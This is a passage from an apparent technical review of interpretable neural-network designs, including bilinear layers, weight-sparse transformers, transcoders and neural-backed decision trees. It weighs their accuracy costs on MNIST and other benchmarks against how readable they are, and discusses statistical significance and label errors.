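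For the inputs (3, 2), this gives ¼(25 − 1) = 6, which is their product. The two inputs interact in the product, but the right-hand side is a difference of two terms that a person can examine separately.

When the input is an image, an eigenvector has one weight per pixel, so a person can view it as a picture. Its term is large if the image matches either the picture or its negative, because squaring removes the sign. A match counts for the digit if the eigenvalue is positive and against it if negative.

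### Eigenvectors of handwritten digits

The MNIST network that Pearce and colleagues built has a linear step, a bilinear layer and another linear step that produces the ten scores. The bilinear layer is the only nonlinear part, so the sum of squares describes the whole network. Each digit in one of their networks had 512 eigenvectors, but only a small fraction had eigenvalues large enough to matter. Keeping a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. Even ten per digit would make 100 pictures, fewer than the 176 in Elazar and Taylor's smallest mixture of experts.

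That 0.01-point drop in accuracy comes from shortening the network to read it. Pearce and colleagues reported no matching figure for an ordinary layer on MNIST, so their results don't show how much accuracy the bilinear design itself loses.

Many of the pictures are easy to interpret. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The most important negative eigenvector for 4 marks a place where extra ink would most likely turn the digit into a 9. For the awkward 4, a person could check how much this term lowered the score for 4.

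Individual decisions can still take work to follow. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive pictures for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network got it right only because the negative pictures counted less against 5 than against the other digits. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are generally less friendly to people than those from other methods, although they follow directly from the weights.

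The training method affects how readable the pictures are. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, removes many of the small eigenvalues, leaving fewer pictures to inspect, but barely changes what the important pictures look like. Adding random noise to the training images makes the pictures cleaner and more like digits. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase.

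Without noise, some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink, which is a sign of overfitting. To confirm that these weights mattered, Pearce and colleagues designed a faint pattern from the weights alone, without running the network. The pattern touched only pixels with ink in fewer than 1% of images. Adding it to test images made the network misread many of them as the digit the researchers had chosen. Reading the weights revealed a fault that ordinary test accuracy would have missed, because normal test images rarely have ink in those pixels.

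Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a puzzle with a known answer. The task is to label an MNIST image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular 1 or the negative of that 1. Other researchers had worked out the rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant eigenvector, which was a picture of the 1 used in the rule. The comparison is slightly unfair, since their method cannot analyse the original network.

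### Bilinear layers in language models

Language models give a better measure of what the bilinear design costs. Many current models use gated layers, which also multiply two sets of weighted sums but first pass one set through a nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models of about 30 million parameters on simple stories, with a bilinear layer or one of two gated layers, ReGLU and SwiGLU:

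| Layer | Loss after equal passes over the data | Loss after equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

A loss of 1.337 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 26.3%, and a loss of 1.321 means 26.7%. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes over the data to match the bilinear layer, but each pass took longer, so the difference almost disappeared when training time was equal.

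Researchers can also convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinear function from its layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

A later experiment also made the attention layers, which move information between words, bilinear. The researcher trained four language models of about 500 million parameters and compared how much text each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference. Replacing the usual attention as well raised the amount of text needed by about 4%, and those models also had about 10% more parameters. Smaller bilinear models in the same project did much worse, possibly because the training settings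 suited ordinary attention at that size. The researcher estimates that bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15% worse than ordinary attention to 10% better.

So the design sacrifices little accuracy, but a language model built this way is still much harder to read than a digit network, because the sum of squares describes only one layer. Two consecutive bilinear layers produce products of four inputs, and a language model has many layers, with attention between them. Pearce and colleagues therefore examined one layer at a time. They also needed a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of these units fairly well, with correlations above 0.75 when the unit was active.

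They illustrate the approach with a small mechanism that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not". It responds only when a negation and a word with a clear sentiment occur together. But they picked this example by hand, and an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of only 0.66 with the unit's actual activity.

### Pruned digit networks

Another way to simplify a network is to remove most of its connections. An early experiment used a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 32 units, 26,432 weights and an accuracy of just over 95%. The researchers removed weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and retrained the network. With 539 weights left, 2% of the original, its accuracy was 90.5%. They then drew the whole calculation as a diagram, which had 963 points and 1,173 connections and was still hard to follow.

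A second version was easier to read although it kept 95% of the weights. The researchers pruned only the later layers and left the first intact, because a person can view its weights as 32 pictures. Accuracy rose to 93.5%, and the rest of the calculation fitted in one diagram per digit. The diagrams showed, for example, that the score for 2 was always the same, so the network chose 2 only when every other score was low.

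The approach did not work well for CNNs. A CNN applies each filter across the whole image, so even a filter with one remaining weight creates many connections in the diagram. The researchers pruned one CNN until its accuracy fell to 80%, and the diagram for a single digit still had 1,659 points. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of readability by itself, because readability also depends on whether a person can see what the remaining weights do together.

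### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models. They first tried a milder restriction on the activity of neurons, the individual units in a layer. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2022 design in which a layer's neurons compete, so that a strongly active one suppresses the rest. More of the neurons each represented a single idea, but the suppressed ones still carried a mixture of information at low strength, which a later step in the network could amplify. Restricting the connections makes it harder for a network to carry information this way.

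In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers measured how readable a model was by counting the connections in the smallest circuit they could find for each of 20 simple tasks. A circuit is a part of the network that can do the task. Each task requires the model to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. To find each circuit, a search program froze as many units as it could at their average activity while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15,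 which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it:

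1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied value decides which mark comes next.

A more complicated circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding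 than a plausible diagram. But the tasks were simple, and each of the three circuits studied in detail took about a day of a researcher's time.

Gao and colleagues also measured the trade-off between capability and readability directly. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A larger model has more possible places for its connections, so training can produce a better arrangement. The trade-off exists at every size they tested, but larger models offer better combinations of capability and readability.

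Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. The zero weights save little computation because training still computes an update for every possible weight. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out training the most capable models this way. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and says the team accepts the drawback of having to train new models because the circuits are so clean.

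The small circuits also may not describe what the full model does. The search program looks for any small part of the network that gets the task right when everything else is frozen. That part might work differently from the full model, in which the other units are active. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average activity is an imperfect test. The figure of 16 is therefore good evidence that sparse models contain smaller working circuits, but weaker evidence that people can understand the models 16 times more easily.

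### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains only one task, and the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text that a model was trained on. Their automated method has four steps:

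1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not.
4. Keep the best rule and test it again on ten samples of new text.

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss back to within 0.0001 of the original, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A weight passes if its rule recovers at least 75% of the effect and the opposite rule recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

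The table shows how many of the nonzero weights in the sample passed, first on the text used to write the rules and then reliably on new text:

| Model | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule as the dense one. Nearly nine in ten of the dense model's initial successes failed when tested on new text. Absolute rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

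Even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. More weights may be understandable than this suggests, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and could not easily express a condition such as "inside an open quotation". But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found one neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. A person would still have to work out how the neuron combines them.

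### Replacing a layer of a trained model

Training a readable model from scratch does not explain the models that people already use. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators that convert the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

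A more common approach replaces one layer of a trained model with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to imitate the original with only a few units active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will then have a clear meaning. The increase in the model's loss after the swap measures the second kind of accuracy cost, the error that the replacement adds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured this increase in Pythia 160M, a small language model. They replaced part of its sixth layer with a transcoder of 32,768 units, of which 32 could be active at once. The loss rose to about that of a copy of the model saved after 25% of its training data. Models improve fastest early in training, so the increase is smaller than it sounds, but it came from changing only one layer.

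They then tried to describe the transcoder in plain English. One language model looked at texts that activated a unit and wrote a one-sentence explanation. A second model read the explanation and a new text and estimated how active the unit should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose adjusted these estimates to match the overall distribution of the true values, then fed them into the network in place of those values. If the explanations were good enough, the network would work about as well as before.

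When every unit was rewritten, the network's loss was similar to that of a copy trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Replacing the layer's entire output with zeros gave a similar result, so the explanations gave the network little more useful information than none. The rewritten version did better than zeros when it matched the true distribution more closely, but Paulo and Belrose could not produce enough estimates to test this properly, because the main experiment already needed about 327 million.

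The second model's main error was activating units that should have been inactive. Only 32 of the 32,768 units should be active on any token. Even if the model correctly recognized inactive units 99% of the time, it would wrongly activate about 330 per token, ten times the true number. Its actual rate was about 80%, so it wrongly activated more than 6,500. Adjusting the estimates removed many of these errors but also many correct activations. An explanation such as "words about sport" may look right to a person who sees the unit respond to football reports, yet be far too vague for predicting when the unit is inactive.

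This experiment tested short, automatically written explanations in one small model, so more detailed ones may do better. But it measured how well the network works when it has to rely on the explanations, which is a demanding test that most explanations are never given.

### Keeping more of the original layer

Part of the performance lost when a transcoder replaces a layer comes from the transcoder's form: its output is a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers, one for each active unit. With 32 active units in a layer that produces 768 numbers, the output can vary in at most 32 independent ways for any given set of active units. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that this is too restrictive and propose a layer called a Mixture of Decoders.

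Their layer first computes a full set of hidden values z, as the original layer does. A gate then selects a few experts from a large collection. Each expert n turns all the hidden values into an output with its own weight matrix W_n, and the layer adds up the results:

output = Σ aₙ Wₙᵀz,

where aₙ is the strength that the gate gives to expert n, and is zero for most of them. In the version for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, there are 21,490 experts. Separate matrices for all of them would need about 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by letting the experts share one matrix, so that each expert has only its own set of scaling factors for the 768 outputs. If the shared matrix gives (4, 2) and an expert's factors are (0.5, 3), the expert's output is (2, 6). The whole layer then needs 37.7 million weights, the same as the transcoder in their comparison.

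They tested both kinds of layer, along with an improved transcoder with a direct linear path from input to output, in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The Mixture of Decoders gave a lower loss at every number of active units, and its error in imitating the original layer was up to ten times smaller.

Oldfield and colleagues also checked whether the experts were as meaningful as the transcoder's units. In 34 tests, they looked for a single expert or unit that could recognize a known category, such as a news topic, and the experts did about as well as the units. Strengthening a single expert while the model wrote text also produced a shared theme about as often as strengthening a single unit. On these measures, the experts were about as easy to interpret as the units, even though replacing part of the model with them reduced its performance less.

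However, the measures do not capture everything a reader has to understand. A transcoder unit adds a fixed list of numbers to the output, while an expert transforms thousands of hidden values from an unreadable step. A person can see which experts were active and what kind of text activates them, but may find it harder to say what each one did. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from leaving more of the original layer unexplained.

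The third drawback also remains. In GPT-2, the replacement has about eight times as many weights as the layer it replaces, and the gate must score every expert for every token. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the field as a whole, that training sparse models or extra readable layers takes substantial computation. They propose decomposing the weights of existing dense models instead.

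Making some parts of a language model easier to interpret may not require training a new model from scratch. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers continued training a finished model so that each attention unit drew on only a few earlier tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, which suggests that many of the removed connections had contributed little to it. This method makes only the attention layers easier to interpret.

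Replacing parts of the model may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders can, and they used this to trace circuits through the original neurons. This adds no replacement error because the network is unchanged. A short list of neurons still has to be interpreted, however, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

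## What a difference in digit accuracy can show

Researchers usually report MNIST accuracy to two decimal places. The test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image. The gap between an interpretable digit model and a black box is therefore only one or two images in some comparisons and hundreds in others.

### Mistakes instead of percentages

The table restates three results as numbers of mistakes. The comparison models are the better of Li and colleagues' two baseline networks, Elazar and Taylor's unlimited mixture, and Frosst and Hinton's CNN.

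| Interpretable model | Its mistakes | Mistakes of the comparison model | Accuracy cost (points) | Ratio of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 78 | 76 | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| 65,536 linear experts | 118 | 59 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| Distilled soft tree | 324 | 79 | 2.45 | 4.1 |

The soft tree made about four times as many mistakes as the CNN, although their accuracies were 96.76% and 99.21%. The difference is easier to notice when a task combines several digits. If mistakes are independent, the CNN would misread about 4% of five-digit ZIP codes and the tree about 15%.

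### Gaps that could be luck

A different sample of digits would have given slightly different counts. Yadav and Bottou use a standard formula for this uncertainty. If a model has an error rate of ν on n images, the 95% margin is

ν ± 2√(ν(1 − ν)/n).

An error rate of 1% on MNIST has a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which means 100 mistakes give or take 20.

This margin is too pessimistic for comparing two models on the same images. Most test images are easy for both models and a few are hard for both, and neither kind helps to decide which model is better. Only the disputed images matter, those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each disputed image would be like a coin toss, and the lead of heads over tails in D tosses is typically about √D. Let a be the number of images that only the first model gets wrong, and b the number that only the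 second gets wrong. The first model is worse, with 95% confidence, when

a − b ≥ 1.7√(a + b).

The prototype network made two more mistakes than its baseline, so a − b = 2. The models must therefore disagree on at least two images, so a significant difference would have to be at least 1.7√2 = 2.4, and more with every further disagreement. A difference of two images can therefore never be significant. Yadav and Bottou calculate that four can be enough, but their formula gives that result only if the models disagree on no other image. Even that is generous, because if the models were equally accurate, the four images would be like four coin tosses, which all come up heads one time in 16, or 6%.

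The difference between 118 and 59 mistakes is significant whichever images the two models got wrong. At most 118 + 59 = 177 images were misclassified by only one of the models, so a difference of about 23 mistakes would be significant, or about 26 on a stricter test that allows for a difference in either direction. The actual difference is 59. The soft tree made 245 more mistakes than its CNN, which is also far above the difference of at most 39 that the stricter test requires.

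Accuracy may be truly lower even when the measured gap is not statistically significant. The prototype network and its baseline may disagree on as many as 154 images. If they do, the margin of error on their difference is about 25 images, and the result is compatible with both no loss of accuracy and a true loss of about 0.3 percentage points.

### Repeated training

The paired test compares two trained networks. A claim about prototypes in general must also account for random variation in training, which usually starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that two runs can reach nearly the same accuracy and still give different answers on individual images, a difference researchers call churn.

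In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc trained an ordinary network on MNIST four times. Its accuracy averaged 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or 10 test images. If Li and colleagues' networks vary as much, two runs of the same network would typically differ by about 14 images, seven times the gap between the prototype network and its baseline. Elazar and Taylor's gap of 59 images is about four times this typical difference, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it.

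Training luck can matter more on harder images, such as those in CIFAR-10. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 training runs of one network that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. Comparing the best of several runs of an interpretable model with a single run of a black box could easily hide an accuracy loss of half a point.

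A network may score higher than others trained the same way only because of a lucky run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 network that averaged 94.42% accuracy but exceeded 95% with some random seeds. To check whether the higher-scoring networks were better, the study divided the test images into two parts and compared each network's results on both. It concludes that nearly all the variation was noise from the limited number of test images. A single reported accuracy includes this noise, much of which can be removed by averaging several runs.

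### Thirty years with the same test images

Researchers have compared models on the same 10,000 MNIST test images for decades. If they keep the designs that score best, their models may gradually become suited to those images. Yadav and Bottou checked for this by reconstructing 50,000 more test digits that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never distributed. LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.82% on the standard test images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, a difference of 26 mistakes per 10,000 images.

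The comparisons between models were more consistent across the two sets of images than the accuracies were. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines each had the same best setting on both sets. For networks with one hidden layer, the best size changed from 700 units to 1,100, but the differences between sizes in this range were not significant.

The difference in accuracy between two models on MNIST is more reliable than either model's accuracy, which Yadav and Bottou attribute to testing both models on the same images. Suppose one model makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170, and they disagree on 50 images, of which the first gets 40 wrong. The conclusion that the first model is worse holds even after correcting for up to 4,545 comparisons on the same test set. But after correcting for only 50 experiments, the first model's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, a range that includes the second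 model's 1.7%.

### The ceiling and the answer key

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that good and very good candidates get almost the same score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* observes that the best models correctly classify all but a few pathological MNIST images. VGG-11 makes 37 mistakes, so a design that removed a tenth of them would classify about four more images correctly, barely enough for the paired test to detect. On a benchmark of the same size where the black box gets 5% wrong, removing a tenth of the mistakes would add 50 correct images. The ceiling can also hide a loss of accuracy. If an interpretable design lacks an ability that only unusual images require, MNIST contains too few such images to reveal the weakness.

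Some of the remaining mistakes are errors in the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag test images whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. The program flagged 100 MNIST images, and for 15 of them, fewer than three workers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the program's alternative for ten of the 15, and the other five had no clear correct answer. The workers saw only flagged images, so the test set may contain more label errors.

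A model that recognized every digit perfectly would therefore score at most about 99.9%. If VGG-11 read those ten images correctly, more than a quarter of its 37 recorded mistakes were errors in the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) similarly finds that in photograph benchmarks, images selected because models fail on them are especially likely to have wrong labels. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports label errors in the MNIST training images too.

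Wrong labels should do little harm to a paired comparison on MNIST, because two good models will usually be marked wrong on the same mislabelled images. They are a greater problem on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, where Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels. Larger networks reproduced these wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, but the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 6%. Random label noise shrinks the measured accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a black box, but systematic errors like these can exaggerate it, because a black box that repeats them is scored as correct.

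### Which black box to compare

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on how much effort went into the black box used for comparison. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports accuracies of 96.03%, 98.07%, 98.92% and 99.08% for four ordinary networks on MNIST. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree would be 0.7 points more accurate than the weakest of these and 2.3 points less accurate than the strongest.

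Parekh and colleagues list Li and colleagues' prototype network at 99.2%, 0.3 points above their own black box. This gap doesn't show that interpretability improved accuracy, because the prototype network was trained for 1,500 passes over randomly distorted images, which can improve an ordinary network too. Li and colleagues' own comparison is fairer, since both of their baselines had the same training.

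Even a simple baseline can be hard to train well. Yadav and Bottou reproduced a published error rate of 1.6% for a network with one hidden layer only when they updated its weights after every five images or fewer. Comparing an interpretable model with a carelessly trained version of this network would understate the loss of accuracy from interpretability.

### The same methods on harder images

Each MNIST image shows one small, centred digit on a blank background, and there are only ten classes. A given pixel therefore plays a similar role in many images, which helps models that assign a fixed weight or rule to each pixel. In photographs, a dog can appear anywhere, at any size and against any background, so a pixel's role varies more from image to image.

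Parekh and colleagues tested two interpretable designs on four datasets, including QuickDraw, which consists of quick sketches of objects. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) adds up learned features using weights that change with the image. FLINT, their own system, trains an ordinary network together with an interpreter. The interpreter condenses the network's internal activity into 24 to 36 attributes, such as a vertical stroke, and computes its answer from a weighted sum of them. The table gives average accuracies over four runs, with the accuracy cost in brackets.

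| Dataset | Black box | SENN | FLINT's interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.4% (0.5) | 98.3% (0.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 84.2% (6.2) | 86.8% (3.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 77.8% (6.9) | 84.0% (0.7) |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.5% (−0.2) | 85.4% (−0.1) |

The accuracy gap between SENN and the black box, in percentage points, was more than ten times as large on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) as on MNIST (digits). But SENN made about 1.5 times as many mistakes as the black box on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1.6 times as many on Fashion-MNIST. The gap grew mainly because the black box itself made more mistakes on clothing and photographs.

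Frosst and Hinton's distilled trees follow the same pattern. Their accuracy loss rose from 2.45 points on MNIST to 14.9 on capital letters, while the ratio of mistakes rose only from 4.1 to 4.6. The ratio measured on digits may therefore be a better guide to harder data than the loss in points. This is not dependable, however, since SENN lost no accuracy on QuickDraw and the ratio for FLINT's interpreter fell almost to 1 on CIFAR-10.

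Other designs have kept their accuracy on much larger benchmarks. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, replaced the last layer of a trained image network with a decision tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. It works as follows:

1. The last layer of the original network has one list of weights per class. A program pairs the classes with the most similar lists, then pairs the resulting groups, until it has a tree containing all the classes.
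2. Each branching point gets the average of the lists below it. Wan and colleagues name it after a category that its classes share, such as "mammal" for cats and dogs.
3. For a new image, the earlier layers of the network produce a list of features. Each branching point compares these with the lists on its branches and gives each branch a probability.
4. The tree multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the class with the highest product.

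Extra training then teaches the network to make these broader distinctions. The best trees reached 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.62% for the original network, and 76.60% on ImageNet, compared with 77.23%. An earlier tree method had lost 17.5 points on ImageNet.

Wan and colleagues also built trees by older methods on the features of the same network, a ResNet-18, and tested them on datasets with more classes:

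| Final step | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Neural-backed tree | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Standard decision tree | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Older tree with weighted sums | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

With ten classes, every tree came within about a point of the ordinary network, but with 200 classes, the older trees lost 12 and 48.5 points. A ten-class test like MNIST could not have shown how differently these methods would scale.

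The extra training that Wan and colleagues used for the neural-backed tree also improved the network's ordinary last layer, which then reached 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet. Compared with this fairer baseline, the tree gained 0.13 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 2.32 on TinyImageNet, although it had seemed to lose no accuracy on either of these larger datasets. Wan and colleagues' network also reached 94.97% on CIFAR-10, while Parekh and colleagues' black box reached only 84.7%, though both were versions of ResNet-18. FLINT's interpreter was 0.7 points less accurate than that black box, but would be 11 points less accurate than the stronger network.

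Much like the prototype designs, the neural-backed tree leaves most of the network unexplained. A person can see that the network classified an image as an animal and then as a mammal, but not how it reached either classification.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Test accuracy describes how a model behaves on images like those in the test set, and small changes to the images can matter even for digits. A rounding error by the makers of MNIST left the average digit half a pixel off-centre, a shift that a person would not notice. Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images.

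Two models with the same accuracy can respond differently to such changes. In a large study of image, language and medical systems, researchers trained several copies of each model that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical test accuracy, but their results on stress tests, which included unfamiliar data and irrelevant changes to the input, sometimes varied ten times as much as their test accuracy did.

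Wan and colleagues found a similar difference between two CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary ResNet-18 and its neural-backed tree, whose test accuracies were within 0.15 points. They tested whether each model could assign kinds of object that were not in the training data, such as turtles, to the right broad category. The tree correctly separated animals from vehicles 74.79% of the time, and the ordinary network did so 66.08% of the time. For separating carnivores from hoofed animals, the figures were 67.78% and 51.37%.

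The comparison of animals and vehicles is more convincing. Every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle, so both models were choosing between the same two categories. In the other test, the tree chose only between carnivores and hoofed animals, while the ordinary network could also wrongly predict "ship" or "frog". That probably explains part of the 16-point difference. The result for animals and vehicles still suggests that a readable structure can improve behaviour on unfamiliar images, although the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

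Li and colleagues noticed that the terms they added to make their prototypes realistic also seemed to reduce overfitting. On the car images, accuracy fell by 4.7 points from training to test with the prototypes and by 5.6 points without them. That 0.9-point difference amounts to little more than one of the 154 test images, so it is only weak evidence of reduced overfitting.

### Measuring interpretability

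Most digit studies measure only the accuracy side of the trade-off. Frosst and Hinton, Li and colleagues, and Elazar and Taylor support their claims of interpretability with pictures of filters, prototypes and experts. Tan and colleagues likewise present pictures of characteristic pen strokes that they consider "human-intuitive". Readers can form an opinion of such pictures but cannot use them to judge whether one model is twice as interpretable as another, or whether a gain in readability was worth half a point of accuracy.

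The easiest remedy is to count something, as Elazar and Taylor did with their experts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) considers both the number of formulas that turn concepts into an answer and the complexity of each formula. Extra formulas helped mainly when the list of concepts was incomplete, or when the link between concepts and answers varied between kinds of input. A person can directly inspect a model with two sets of weights, whereas some competing designs produce new weights for every input.

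Parekh and colleagues counted how many attributes mattered to each answer by dividing each attribute's contribution by the largest one and counting those above a threshold. If three attributes contribute 4, 2 and 0.2, their relative contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.05, so two pass a threshold of 0.2. By this measure, FLINT's explanations were shorter than SENN's on all four datasets.

Counts of prototypes or experts are more useful for comparing models of the same kind than models of different kinds, because 15 prototypes are not necessarily as easy to understand as 15 linear experts. A short explanation can also be meaningless, as with Elazar and Taylor's experts that always gave the same answer.

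Another measure, fidelity, is the share of inputs on which an explanation model gives the same answer as the model it explains. FLINT's interpreter agreed with its network on 98.7% of MNIST images and 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images. For LIME, a common post-hoc method that fits a simple model around each input, fidelity fell from 95.6% on MNIST to 31.5% on CIFAR-10. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours FLINT, which can use the network's internal activity. Still, an explanation method that works on digits can fail on photographs. High fidelity does not mean a person understands the explanation, since a copy of the black box would have perfect fidelity.

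Tests with people address understanding more directly. Parekh and colleagues showed 20 people pictures of ten QuickDraw attributes with written descriptions, some deliberately wrong. The participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and with the wrong ones 8.8%. This is good evidence that people could recognize what the attributes represented, but it does not show that they could predict the model's answers or find its mistakes.

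Wan and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's mistakes from its explanations alone. Each participant saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. People were right in 237 of 600 cases with the tree's decisions, and in 87 with heat maps and class probabilities for the ordinary network. Guessing would have given about 200, so the tree helped only slightly, and the heat maps seem to have misled people. The tree's result was modest partly because the researchers hid its last decision, where about 37% of its mistakes occurred.

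In a second test, people had to identify severely blurred photographs. They were right 27.2% of the time without help and 42.5% when they saw both models' answers and explanations. The tree and the ordinary network always disagreed and were each right in 30% of cases, but people sided with the tree 52% of the time and with the network 28%. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the tree, though the models' equal accuracy means this trust was not fully justified.

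In a third test, people were asked which explanation they trusted more when both models gave the same answer. Among those with a preference, 65.9% chose the tree's explanation, rising to 73.5% when the shared answer was wrong. Explanations that make mistakes more convincing could therefore score higher on a measure based on preference.

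## Comparisons across many tabular datasets

In a table of loan applications or patient records, each row is one case and each column is a variable such as income or blood pressure. People usually choose these variables because they expect them to matter, whereas a single pixel of a digit image means little by itself. In comparisons across hundreds of such tables, interpretable models often match black boxes, but they tend to fall behind when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of variables.

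### How a GAM makes a prediction

A GAM adds up one contribution per variable:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

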